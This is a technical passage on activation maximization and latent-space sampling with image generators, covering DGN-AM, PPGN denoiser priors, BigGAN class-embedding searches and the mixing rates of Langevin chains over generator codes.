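The effect of $JJ^\top$ becomes clear from the singular value decomposition of $J$. It finds a set of perpendicular directions $u_i$ in pixel space, at most 4,096 of them, and a number $s_i$ for each that states how strongly the code moves the image that way. Then

$$J J^\top g = \sum_i s_i^2\,(u_i \cdot g)\,u_i$$

Only the directions $u_i$ appear in the sum, so the generator removes every other part of the gradient. If $g$ were random static, on average 2.6% of its squared length would remain. This is how a generator suppresses the noisy patterns that produce fooling images. The factor $s_i^2$ rescales what remains. If the code moves the image ten times as strongly in one direction as in another, the same pixel gradient produces a hundred times as much movement in the first direction.

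*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes the filtering in a related setting, attacks that use a generator to reconstruct a classifier's private training data. In a test with a generator trained on faces, the classifier's gradient stayed poorly aligned with the directions in which the generator could change the image throughout the search. The classifier's confidence still rose steadily, so a search can apparently succeed using only the small part of the gradient that the generator can follow. The paper calls the filtering a projection, which is slightly too simple because a projection wouldn't rescale the directions it keeps.

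Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, prove a more geometric version for smooth, invertible generators. If distances along the surface of generated data are defined as those between the corresponding codes, a gradient step on the code gives the same result as a gradient step along the surface, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. They tested the method on proteins. For images, *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) warns that the generator distorts distances, so distances between codes do not match distances between the images.

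Multiplying the code gradient by $(J^\top J)^{-1}$ undoes the rescaling. The image then moves by $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top g$, which is a true projection, but each step requires solving a system of 4,096 equations. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) uses a correction of this kind to make the path independent of how the codes are laid out. It also penalizes entering regions where the generator's output is uncertain, because plain gradient steps can move a code outside the regions covered in training. The prior over codes still matters when the search is restricted to the generator's range, because not every image in that range is realistic.

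With all three terms, the update for codes is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(h_t) + \epsilon_2\, J^\top g + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

The generator also filters the noise. Random noise $n$ added to the code changes the image by about $Jn$, which may alter an object's shape or position, whereas random noise added to pixels looks like static.

### How much comes from having fewer dimensions

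It is tempting to credit any improvement in mixing to the shorter length of the code. Gareth Roberts and Jeffrey Rosenthal worked out in 1998 how the cost of Langevin sampling grows with the number of dimensions $d$. For smooth targets made of independent, identically distributed coordinates, the number of steps grows as $d^{1/3}$ when the sampler includes the accept-or-reject check. The saving from a shorter code is then

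$$\left(\frac{154{,}587}{4{,}096}\right)^{1/3} \approx 3.4$$

Grenioux, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *On Sampling with Approximate Transport Maps*, give a less favourable rate of $\sqrt{d}$ for a broader class of single-peaked targets, which would reduce the saving to a factor of about 6. The approximate sampler of Nguyen and colleagues has no accept-or-reject check, so both figures are rough guides. Each step also takes more computation, because the gradient has to pass through the generator. Gabrié (2026), in *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, cautions that overall efficiency may therefore not improve at all.

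Both rates apply to targets with one peak. With two separate peaks, a shorter code may hardly help. If the peaks differed in all 4,096 coordinates as they do in the two-Gaussian illustration, the density midway between them would still be only about $10^{-222}$ of the density at a peak. A large gain has to come from how the generator arranges images in code space.

### How much comes from the shape of code space

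The arrangement can help even within a single mode. The full rate that Grenioux and colleagues quote is $\kappa\sqrt{d}$, where $\kappa$ measures how unevenly the target is stretched. For a Gaussian, it is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. A mode that is 100 times as long as it is wide has a $\kappa$ of 10,000. Sampling it is slow because the steps have to be small enough for the width, so the chain needs many of them to cover the length. A generator that makes the mode round in code space reduces the number of steps by a factor of up to 10,000. When Grenioux and colleagues tested this on a badly stretched Gaussian in 128 dimensions, Langevin sampling over codes outperformed sampling the target directly, even when the generator corrected the stretching imperfectly.

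The generator can also bring separate modes together. Take a generator whose code is a single number $z$ from a standard normal distribution, and let every pixel have the same value:

$$G(z) = 0.5\tanh(10z)$$

The function $\tanh$ runs from −1 to 1 and changes quickly near zero. For most positive $z$, every pixel is very close to 0.5, and for most negative $z$ it is very close to −0.5, the centres of the two modes in the two-Gaussian illustration. To move between the modes, a chain in pixel space has to change 154,587 values together, while a chain in code space only has to change the sign of $z$. The prior over $z$ peaks at zero, so no low-probability region separates the two signs. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per step, a Langevin chain that follows this prior becomes nearly independent of its starting point within several hundred steps.

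The formula that makes the crossing easy also produces some images between the modes. If an in-between image is one whose pixels lie between −0.45 and 0.45, the corresponding codes lie between about −0.147 and 0.147. About 12% of samples from the standard normal distribution fall in that range and produce washed-out images that belong to neither mode. Changing the 10 in the formula to 100 reduces the share to 1.2% but makes the crossing ten times as steep.

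The slope of the original generator is already very uneven:

$$\frac{dG}{dz} = \frac{5}{\cosh^2(10z)}$$

The slope is 5 at the crossing, $z = 0$, and about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ at $z = 1$. Since a gradient step moves the image in proportion to the square of the slope, the same pixel gradient has more than $10^{16}$ times as much effect at the crossing as at $z = 1$. Away from the crossing, the classifier has practically no influence on the code, so the noise and the prior have to move it. At the crossing, a fixed step size may move the code far to one side.

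Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, prove that some such price is unavoidable. They consider any generator with Gaussian codes and ask how much it must stretch small changes in the code. To reproduce two equally weighted Gaussians with centres $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest stretching factor must be at least

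$$\sigma \exp\left(\frac{\|m_2 - m_1\|^2}{8\sigma^2}\right)$$

For the two-Gaussian illustration this is $e^{d/8}$, the inverse of the factor by which each Gaussian's density falls between its centre and the midpoint. The barrier in pixel space becomes a slope in the generator. If the modes are completely disconnected, no finite slope is enough. A generator with a limited slope must put some probability in the gap, in an amount that depends on the distance between the modes and not on the number of dimensions. In large generators such as BigGAN and StyleGAN2, the slope is limited to make training stable.

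The condition network can make it harder again for a chain to move between modes. Suppose that a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for images in both modes and 0.01 for those in between. The latent posterior then dips by a factor of 90 between the modes, which slows a chain but doesn't stop it. If the researcher strengthens the classifier's term by raising its probability to the tenth power, the dip becomes a factor of about $3 \times 10^{19}$.

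Experiments with invertible generators show that barriers between modes can easily persist in latent space. Grenioux and colleagues trained one such generator to reproduce a mixture of four Gaussians and found that Langevin chains over its codes switched modes less reliably as the dimension increased towards 256. In a physics model with two well-separated states, the chains never left their starting state. Gabrié, reviewing these and other results, concludes that local samplers in latent space work well despite uneven stretching and many dimensions but move poorly between modes.

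Their task was harder than activation maximization in one respect, because they had an exact target and had to correct every error in the generator, including any probability it put in the gaps. In activation maximization, the generator's own distribution serves as the prior, and only the condition network can remove the in-between images. *MCMC Should Mix* (2020) has a setup closer to this one. It learns a correction factor on top of a generator's distribution so that chains over codes can cross between modes of the data.

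### Mixing in deeper layers

Nguyen and colleagues based their move to latent codes on experiments by Bengio and colleagues, who had proposed that Markov chains mix faster in the deeper layers of a well-trained network. They suggested this happens because deeper layers better disentangle the factors behind an image, such as an object's identity, its pose and the lighting, into separate features. They expected this to flatten the thin, curved regions where images concentrate and to make plausible images fill a larger share of the available space.

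They give the example of photographic negatives. If a single feature, the "reverse video bit", distinguishes a picture from its negative, a chain over features only has to flip that bit to move between the two. The code $z$ in the $\tanh$ generator plays the same role.

They tested the idea on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and grey-scale faces of 48 by 48 pixels, comparing chains in the first and second layers of deep belief networks and contractive autoencoders. On digits, a first-layer chain stayed on the same digit for 25 samples, while a second-layer chain moved among several. On faces, the second-layer chain of an autoencoder passed quickly from women to men through a range of expressions.

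To measure mixing on the faces, Bengio and colleagues counted how many classes appeared in runs of 10 or 20 samples from the autoencoders and 100 from the belief networks. The deeper chains visited more classes with both kinds of network. To assess sample quality, the team fitted a density to 10,000 samples from each model and calculated the log-likelihood of held-out images under it. For the autoencoders, this rose with depth from 68 to 121 on digits and from 592 to 2,110 on faces. Since the samples improved too, blur is unlikely to explain the faster mixing.

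The sizes of the networks are further evidence that shape matters more than dimension. On digits, the second-layer codes had 1,000 or 1,024 numbers, more than the image's 784 pixels. In the belief network for faces, the first layer had 512 units and the second had 1,024, so the chain that visited more classes ran in the larger space.

Bengio and colleagues also tested the space between images by averaging a face with its 200th-nearest neighbour. Averaging the pixels could produce two overlapping mouths, but averaging the second-layer codes and decoding the result gave a face with one mouth. Interpolating between examples of different classes in pixel space went through implausible patterns, while interpolating between their second-layer codes almost jumped from one class to the other. A steep generator such as the $\tanh$ example behaves the same way.

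They also added random noise to the codes, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 5, and found that the decoded images stayed more plausible at deeper layers. This is weaker evidence, because the same amount of noise can be large for one layer and small for another. They argued for disentangling, without measuring it directly, from the fact that the deeper features improved classification even though the chains moved between classes more easily.

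The follow-up *Deep Generative Stochastic Networks Trainable by Backprop* (Bengio, Thibodeau-Laufer and colleagues, 2013) again found that a deeper model whose chain included latent features mixed better than shallower models without them.

### From small networks to modern generators

These results are good evidence that a learned code can make mixing easier, but they don't show that every generator's code will. Bengio and colleagues sampled from models of small grey-scale images, with no classifier in the target distribution. Their belief networks also learned a distribution over the top-layer features in training. The codes in DGN-AM are activations from a layer of an image classifier, which was not trained to model how those activations are distributed.

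Venkatraman and colleagues ran a more modern test on faces of 256 by 256 pixels. They weighted the images from two generators by how well they matched a text prompt, as scored by a separate network, and sampled the latent codes with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a gradient-based relative of Langevin sampling. The first generator, StyleGAN3, has codes of 512 numbers. Its images had an average score of −1.52 before conditioning, and the chains raised this to −0.62. A neural network trained to sample from the same posterior reached 1.23, with slightly less varied images, so the chains had missed many high-scoring codes. They report that the chains sometimes got stuck in poor modes. The second generator, NVAE, has many more latent values, of which they sampled 5,120. The chains did consistently badly on NVAE, which they attribute to the number of dimensions combined with high barriers.

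Nguyen and colleagues also had trouble with codes. When they reproduced DGN-AM, the chain gave the same image after many steps. But its noise had a standard deviation of only $10^{-17}$, so the run gives little evidence about how a chain with substantial noise would mix in the same space.

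## Gradient ascent on the input code of a trained generator

Nguyen and colleagues designed DGN-AM to show clearly what one neuron responds to, not to produce long chains of samples. The method uses ordinary gradient ascent with a generator placed in front of the condition network. They used an existing generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox at the University of Freiburg, who had trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from the values in one of a classifier's layers in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016).

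### A generator that inverts a classifier

The generator is trained on pairs of a photograph $x$ and its code $h = E(x)$, computed by a frozen encoder $E$, and learns to reconstruct $x$ from $h$. The encoder is CaffeNet, cut off after a chosen layer. In the main version of DGN-AM, this layer is fc6, the first fully connected layer, which outputs 4,096 nonnegative values. The generator passes the code through three fully connected layers, arranges the result in a 4 by 4 grid, and doubles its width and height six times to produce a 256 by 256 pixel colour image.

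Training such a generator to minimise the squared difference between its pixels and those of the photograph gives blurred images. The values in fc6 do not record exactly where each blade of grass was, so many different photographs fit the same code, and the image with the lowest expected error is their average. Squared error is also a poor measure of resemblance. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the example of black and white stripes. A plain grey image has half the Euclidean error of the same stripes moved sideways by one stripe, although the moved stripes look more like the original.

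They therefore minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \lambda_{feat}\,\|C(G(h)) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_{adv} \log D(G(h)) \;+\; \lambda_{img}\,\|G(h) - x\|^2$$

The first is the feature loss. A second frozen network, the comparator $C$, extracts features from the generated image and the photograph, and the loss penalises the difference between the two sets of features. The best comparator was usually CaffeNet up to and including the pooling step after its fifth convolutional layer. Features at that depth barely change when a texture shifts by a few pixels but change a lot when the texture is missing, so blurring no longer helps the generator.

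The second is the adversarial loss, which comes from the discriminator $D$, the network that learns to tell generated images from photographs. This loss falls as $D$ gives the generated image a higher probability of being real. To keep the discriminator from becoming too strong for the generator, Dosovitskiy and Brox paused its training whenever its loss dropped below a tenth of the generator's. The third loss is the squared pixel difference again, with a very small weight, which stabilizes training.

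Training versions of the fc6 generator without some of the losses showed what each loss contributes. The pixel loss alone gave the expected blur. The pixel and adversarial losses together gave sharp images of things that were not in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly fits the blur satisfies both. The pixel and feature losses together gave very noisy images, because many unnatural images have the same features as a given photograph. Leaving out only the pixel loss hardly changed the results but made training more sensitive to the choice of settings.

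The weights are 0.01 for the feature loss, 100 for the adversarial loss and 0.000002 for the pixel loss. The large differences between them mainly serve to bring the three losses to comparable sizes, because the feature and pixel losses are sums over many positions.

Training the generator with all three losses instead of only the pixel loss made its reconstructions somewhat less accurate in individual pixels but much more accurate in the features that the comparator measures. On a scale where 100% is the error of picking another test image at random, the pixel error rose from 46% to 55%, while the feature error fell from 79% to 48%.

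Some details of this training affect the later search. The discriminator averages its features over the whole image before classifying it, so it mainly checks local texture. An object's layout has to come from the code and the layers that turn codes into images. The generator also produces only one image per code. Dosovitskiy and Brox explain that feeding it random noise along with the code does not vary the output, because the training set has only one photograph for each code and no loss rewards different outputs.

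Nguyen and colleagues describe the generator as close to a generative model, but not one, because its input codes have no known distribution. A user can't draw a random code from a standard distribution and expect the generator to produce a photograph.

### The search for a code

DGN-AM looks for the code whose image best excites the target neuron, with a small penalty on the length of the code:

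$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; a(G(h)) - \lambda \|h\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

In outline, the search runs as follows:

```
given: generator G, condition network, target neuron,
       s[i] = standard deviation of code value i over validation photographs

h <- random code
repeat for a fixed, small number of steps:
    x <- G(h), fitted to the input size of the condition network
    a <- activation of the target neuron for input x
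    g <- gradient of a with respect to h
         (backwards through the condition network, then through G)
    h <- h + step_size * (g - 0.005 * h / length(h))
    for every i: h[i] <- h[i] limited to the range 0 to 3 * s[i]
    reduce step_size
return G(h)
```

Clipping the code at the end of each iteration keeps the search near codes that the generator can handle. Real fc6 values are never negative, and few lie far above their usual range, so a code outside the limits is unlike those the generator was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues report that clipping substantially improved the images.

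The constraint is still crude because it applies to each value separately. A code with all 4,096 values at their upper limits would satisfy it, though no photograph would produce that code. The penalty on length discourages such extremes but also doesn't account for which values occur together. Nguyen and colleagues later treated this penalty as a Gaussian prior over codes, like the prior that corresponds to the penalty on large pixel values.

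For class outputs, the original method maximises the raw score, so an image can excite a similar class as strongly as the intended one. The images for "hartebeest" and "impala", two kinds of antelope, looked much alike. The images for Indian and African elephants were also much alike, but so were the photographs that most excited those two outputs. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the softmax probability instead, the images showed different patterns for the two elephants, though they called this result preliminary and couldn't fully interpret the patterns.

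### Which layer the generator should invert

Nguyen and colleagues compared generators for four layers of CaffeNet, tuning the search separately for each: the third and fifth convolutional layers and the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7. With codes from the convolutional layers, the images usually repeated the same fragments of an object many times. Codes from the fully connected layers gave much more coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best images.

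The order is reversed for reconstructing photographs. Dosovitskiy and Brox measured a pixel error of 43% from the fifth convolutional layer, 55% from fc6 and 61% from fc7. The error is lower for earlier layers because they keep more detail. But in reconstruction the code comes from a real photograph and its values are already consistent with each other, while activation maximization has to make up the whole code.

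Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that each value in a convolutional code describes only a small area of the image, so the search has to adjust every area separately, without an overall plan such as whether the picture should contain one robin or four. A value in fc6 depends on the whole image and can carry information about the number, size and position of objects, so all the pixels can follow the same layout. The second is that convolutional codes have many more values, which makes good codes harder to find. They note that both could be true and ran no experiment to separate them.

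The layer sizes favour the first explanation. After pooling, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 6 by 6 positions, or 9,216 values, only 2.25 times as many as fc6. By the cube-root rule for Langevin sampling, the larger code would need about 30% more steps. That rule is only a rough guide to gradient ascent, but such a small increase seems unlikely to turn whole objects into scattered fragments. The clipping and the length penalty also treat every value separately, so neither discourages a convolutional code whose areas don't match.

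### Activation and recognisability

Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated a neuron and how recognisable the image was, so a program can't pick the best image by comparing activations. They mention this in a single sentence without figures, but it agrees with earlier work on fooling images, in which static could produce near-certain classifications.

The researchers ran a random search over the penalty weight, the number of steps and the learning rate, and kept the settings that produced the images they judged best-looking. They also relied on their own visual judgement to compare layers, networks and older methods with their own, without a panel of viewers or a numerical score. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective and argue that no rigorous measure of interpretability exists.

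Some of their choices reduce the risk of showing only flattering examples. In the comparison with older methods, they used the classes for which earlier papers had published images, and they printed 120 randomly chosen images for CaffeNet's class outputs. They also checked for copying by finding the most similar training photograph of the same class, measuring similarity in pixels and in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. They saw no sign of memorised photographs.

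A more basic bias remains despite these precautions, because settings chosen for attractive images may also give the generator's tendencies more influence over the result. Nguyen and colleagues examined this separately by training classifiers on scrambled, recoloured and blurred photographs.

### What transferred without retraining

Training a new generator for every network would take a lot of computation, so Nguyen and colleagues tried the same fc6 generator on several other networks. It worked most clearly with an AlexNet classifier trained on 2.5 million photographs from the MIT Places dataset to recognise 205 types of scene. The search produced convincing images of scenes, even though the generator had learned from ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of single objects.

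The method also worked for hidden neurons. This was less certain in advance because many hidden neurons respond to small patterns or parts of objects, while the generator had learned to produce full photographs. Nguyen and colleagues compared the results for CaffeNet with those of an older pixel method that started from averages of real photographs. The two methods often showed the same feature for a given neuron. The generator gave more realistic colours and textures but did worse on the faces of people and animals.

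A better comparison was available for hidden neurons in the Places network. Other researchers had moved a small patch across real photographs to find the regions that mattered to each neuron, then asked people to label those regions. The generated images led to the same conclusions and sometimes added to them. For example, they showed that one neuron that responded to television screens also responded to people on television.

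The third kind of network classified videos into 101 human actions, using a modified version of CaffeNet for the individual frames. The images were reasonable but less sharp. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the changes to the network or the unfamiliar subject matter could be responsible. They also generated videos of 160 frames, but the frames did not lead smoothly into one another, so they suspected that the classifier ignored frame order. They then shuffled the frames of a real video, and the classification hardly changed, which supported their suspicion.

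The generator also worked with networks at different stages of training. Images for CaffeNet became clearer as its accuracy rose over the first 200,000 training steps. Two copies of CaffeNet, one trained on 10% of ImageNet and the other on 25%, memorised their training photographs. Their validation accuracies were 20.2% and 31.5%, compared with 57.4% for the network trained on all of ImageNet. The images generated for these two copies were worse but still recognisable.

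The images for GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, were worse than those for CaffeNet, and the images for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still, although both networks are more accurate classifiers than CaffeNet and were also trained on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues propose that quality falls as the condition network becomes less similar to the encoder. Alternatively, the gradient may deteriorate as it passes through so many layers. GoogLeNet and ResNet are both deeper than CaffeNet and less similar to the encoder, so this experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

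A later experiment with a different generator makes depth look less important. Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, ran a similar search with four ImageNet classifiers, including AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet, and saw no substantial difference between the resulting images. If depth alone degraded the gradient, the ResNet images should have been worse. Their generator, BigGAN, was not built to invert the features of any of these classifiers. The comparison is not exact, because they searched a much shorter code, but it suggests that the fc6 generator works better with networks resembling the one it learned to invert.

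### One composition per neuron

DGN-AM produces nearly the same picture from different random starting codes. Nguyen and colleagues show this in the PPGN paper for the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant. The number of flowers and the viewing angle vary a little, but the images tend to show a close-up of a single plant against a green background. Random photographs of cardoons are far more varied.

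The generated images closely resemble the nine training photographs that most excite the cardoon output neuron. The search had no access to those photographs, so the resemblance is evidence that the search works as an optimiser. But anyone who has the dataset could get a similar impression by sorting it by activation, and the generated images reveal no more of the neuron's range than the top nine photographs do.

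The design causes the lack of variety. As in the noiseless pixel methods, only the random start can make results differ, and the penalty pulls every code towards zero. The original settings also use few steps, which get smaller as the search proceeds, so a code could hardly move from one composition to another.

The composition of a generated image depends on the classifier's training photographs for that class. Many generated images for dog breeds showed patches of fur instead of a whole dog. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were too varied to have a standard view. They took five classes like these, moved the photographs with a standard view of the whole object into new classes, and trained a classifier on all 1,005 classes. The images generated for the new classes showed entire school buses with wheels and windows, and terriers standing on their feet.

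In the original training set, only 2% of the school bus photographs and 4% of the Irish terrier photographs had a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a species of bird. Table lamps and bramblings had both given well-composed images from the start. The share does not explain every case. It was similar for "cup" (18%) and "joystick" (19%), but the generated images for "joystick" often had a standard view, while those for "cup" lacked one.

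They also varied the images produced for one neuron by activating a second neuron at the same time. When the search maximised only the sum of the two activations, the neuron that was easier to activate often dominated and the other object disappeared, so they also penalised the difference between the activations. Combining "prison" with "candles" produced an outdoor view of a prison at night, and combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced people eating lobster from a plate. Such pairs can reveal associations that a search on one neuron misses, but the researcher has to choose the second neuron, and the method doesn't ensure that the results cover the range of images that activate the first neuron in the right proportions.

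### What later generators changed

The fc6 generator looked impressive compared with pixel methods, but it is now judged against newer generators. In *Neural Dynamics of Object Manifold Alignment in the Ventral Stream*, Wang and Ponce (2024) describe DeePSim, a generator named after Dosovitskiy and Brox's losses, as a model of local image patterns. They contrast it with BigGAN, whose inputs describe an object's identity and incidental features of its appearance.

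Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, used StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, to study a network that they had retrained from ImageNet to recognise attributes of faces. StyleGAN2 has an intermediate code $w$, and they searched for

$$w^* = \arg\max_w \; a(G(w)) - \lambda \|w - \hat{w}\|^2$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the centre of the intermediate codes and $a$ is the average activation of a channel. Every search started at $\hat{w}$. This prior is better founded than the pull towards zero in DGN-AM, because the centre is a typical point for the generator. With a large $\lambda$ the results were mostly believable faces. With a smaller one they became caricatures with exaggerated features.

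The faces were more realistic but no more varied across repeated runs, though this is a weak test of variety because the only randomness came from small noise inputs inside the generator. Szabó and colleagues also compared the faces with images from a pixel method for the same channels. The two methods often seemed to show the same imaginary person, which supports the view that the features they shared belong to the channel. Other traits, such as the person's gender, stayed the same over many runs with the generator but were artefacts of the search, so agreement between runs is poor evidence that a feature belongs to the channel.

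A failed search is also usually harder to recognise with a realistic generator than in pixel space. When Szabó and colleagues reversed the sign of more and more of a neuron's largest weights, the search eventually could not move away from $\hat{w}$. The output there is still a face, which a viewer who saw only that image could mistake for the neuron's preferred image.

BigGAN allowed a larger change, because it has two inputs. A class embedding of 128 numbers determines the kind of object, and a random vector $z$ of 140 numbers determines details such as pose. Li and colleagues searched for an embedding $e$ that works for many random vectors at once:

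$$\max_e \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim N(0, I)} \left[ \log p(y=c \mid G(e, z)) \right]$$

They estimated the average from 20 random vectors, replaced the vectors every 20 steps, and ran 200 steps in total. The result is a small image generator for the chosen class. Every new $z$ gives another image without further search, whereas DGN-AM requires a separate search for each image.

The experiments were mainly meant to improve BigGAN, but they also show that a search can make a generator produce images of a class it was not trained on. BigGAN had learned the classes of ImageNet, which do not include hotel rooms. The closest class was "quilt", which gave mostly beds with blankets. With a classifier for Places365, a larger set of scene photographs, the search found an embedding that produced bedrooms with lamps and windows.

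Li and colleagues measured realism across 50 scene classes with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of photographs. FID was 53 for images generated from the nearest ImageNet classes and 41 or 42 for images found by the search, depending on where it started. The share of images that a scene classifier assigned to the intended class rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 57% for real photographs. This rise is weaker evidence than the drop in FID, because the same classifier appears to have guided the search. Variety hardly changed and stayed slightly below that of the photographs.

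They also searched for new embeddings for 50 ImageNet classes in which BigGAN's own images were unusually alike. They estimated that the search closed about half of the gap in variety between BigGAN and real photographs, but their measurements vary. On one measure, the average difference between pairs of images rose from 0.61 to 0.63, less than a quarter of the way to the 0.70 for photographs. On another, the search closed about two-thirds of the gap. The images also became less realistic, with the FID rising from 24 to 38 for searches that began near the original embeddings and to 47 for those that ranged further.

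Unlike the earlier studies, this one surveyed other people about the images. The 52 participants were mostly students, and overall the new images were rated more varied for 42 of the 50 classes and more realistic for 22. Li and colleagues had hand-picked one embedding per class for the survey, so the ratings apply to good results rather than typical ones.

The random vector $z$ does not guarantee variety either. In about 2% of the searches, the embedding gave similar images for every $z$. Adding an explicit reward for variety did not help much and made the images less realistic.

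Studies of the human brain have used BigGAN similarly, replacing the classifier with a network that predicts a brain region's response. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* searches over the latent code and the class input together. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* searches in two stages. It first generates 100 images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and finds the classes with the best average predicted response, then adjusts the random vector within those classes. Because the first stage compares all the classes directly, the search doesn't have to move from one class to another, which is where gradient ascent tends to get stuck.

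Such a generator limits the results to the kinds of image it learned. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* avoids class-based generators for this reason and allows images that don't look natural.

Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured how strongly small changes in the code alter the image in several pretrained generators. A few directions accounted for most of the change, and these directions were similar throughout the code space. A plain gradient step therefore tends to make the same few kinds of change almost anywhere in the space. Correcting for this made finding the code of a given image more efficient, and it could also speed up activation maximization.

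More recent work has replaced the numerical code with text. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a frozen diffusion model to generate an image from a learnable prompt, then passes the gradient from the target neurons back through the image to the prompt. The procedure is the same as in 2016, but the search now also produces words that describe the image.

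## Adding a learned prior over codes to make the search move

The only prior over codes in DGN-AM is a pull towards zero, and its searches tend to end on a single composition. In the PPGN paper, Nguyen and colleagues replaced this pull with a prior learned from the fc6 codes of real photographs, to get better images and a chain that would move between different images of the same class.

### How a denoiser supplies the gradient

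The update requires only the gradient of $\log p(h)$, where $p(h)$ is the distribution of the fc6 codes of photographs. This distribution has no known formula, but a denoising autoencoder can estimate the gradient. The autoencoder is a network $R$ that receives a photograph's code with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every value, and is trained to minimize the squared error between its output and the original code.

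Many clean codes could have led to the same noisy one. The output with the lowest expected error is their average, weighted by how common each clean code is and how likely the noise was to carry it to the observed point. If clean codes are more common on one side of the noisy code, the average lies on that side, so the correction $R(h) - h$ points towards higher density. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that the best possible denoiser satisfies

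$$R(h) = h + \sigma^2\,\frac{\partial \log p(h)}{\partial h} + o(\sigma^2)$$

where the last term becomes negligible compared with $\sigma^2$ as the noise shrinks. Rearranging gives the denoising formula:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(h)}{\partial h} \approx \frac{R(h) - h}{\sigma^2}$$

The accuracy of the approximation can be checked on a single code value with a Gaussian distribution of mean zero and variance $s^2$. The best denoiser shrinks a noisy value $h$ to $h\,s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so the formula gives $-h/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, while the true gradient is $-h/s^2$. If $s$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 0.1, the estimate is 1% too small. If $\sigma$ is also 1, the estimate is half the true gradient. The estimate is exactly right for the distribution of the noisy values, which has variance $s^2+\sigma^2$. This relation, known as Tweedie's identity, holds for other distributions too, and researchers still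 build samplers on it. *Efficient Bayesian Computation Using Plug-and-Play Priors for Poisson Inverse Problems* (2025) starts from it to restore images corrupted by Poisson noise.

Too much training noise therefore blurs the prior. With too little, the network learns only from codes very close to real ones. Alain and Bengio warn that a sampler that moves beyond this region can behave strangely and fail to return.

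The corrections of a trained network may also fail to be the gradient of any function. A walker who returns to the starting point on a hillside has climbed exactly as far as they have descended. Corrections that circulate break this rule, and a search that follows them could go round indefinitely without reaching a peak. Alain and Bengio show that, for the simple autoencoder in one of their experiments, the corrections form a gradient only if the encoder and decoder share their weights, yet they got much better results without sharing. In *Conservativeness of untied auto-encoders*, Im, Belghanzi and Memisevic (2015) derived more general conditions and found that denoising training enforces them only locally.

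With the factor $1/\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\epsilon_1$, the full update for a code is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1\big(R(h_t) - h_t\big) + \epsilon_2\,\frac{\partial \log p(y=c \mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

Each step sends the code through the denoiser to get the prior's correction. The class gradient comes back through the generator, as in DGN-AM.

### PPGN-h: a separate autoencoder

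In the first version, PPGN-h, the denoiser is a fully connected network with seven hidden layers. The layers narrow from 4,096 units to 500 and widen again to 4,096, so the network compresses each code to 500 numbers before reconstructing it. Larger networks did not work better. Nguyen and colleagues trained the denoiser for 100,000 batches of 64 codes, using noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 10% of the mean fc6 activation.

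The sampling chain used $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3) = (10^{-5}, 1, 10^{-5})$. It moved faster than PPGN-x, which searches over pixels, and successive images differed more. But it moved no faster than DGN-AM, and its images were about as good and no more varied.

Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder had learned a poor model of fc6 codes. It is also possible that $\epsilon_1$ was too small for the prior to matter, but later variants with the same $\epsilon_1$ moved faster. This evidence makes a poor model the more likely cause, but it is inconclusive because the corrections in those variants may have been larger.

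### Joint PPGN-h: checking the code against its own image

The next version has no separate denoiser. It turns the code into an image with the generator and then computes the fc6 code of that image with the encoder $E$, the classifier that originally supplied the codes:

$$R(h) = E(G(h))$$

The class gradient can push a code $h$ to a combination of values that no photograph would produce. Because the generator has learned to make natural-looking images, the image $G(h)$ may still look fairly natural. The encoder then computes the code of that image, $E(G(h))$. The correction $E(G(h)) - h$ pulls the search towards this code, and so towards codes that stay nearly the same when they are decoded into an image and encoded again.

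The DGN-AM generator was trained to reconstruct photographs from their codes, with no added noise and no loss for errors in the reconstructed code, so the denoising formula did not strictly apply to it. For Joint PPGN-h, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new generator with a fourth loss, $\|E(G(h)) - h\|^2$, and kept the encoder fixed. During training, they also added noise to the image, the fc6 code and the features of pool5, the pooling layer just before fc6. The noise had a standard deviation of 1 for the image, about 1% of the mean pixel value. For the fc6 code and the pool5 features, the standard deviations were 1 and 4, each about 10% of the mean activation. Larger amounts of noise made training unstable.

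They sampled with $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2) = (10^{-5}, 1)$ and the training noise on all three variables. This chain moved much faster than DGN-AM or PPGN-h and gave better images.

### Noiseless Joint PPGN-h: the original generator with a new correction

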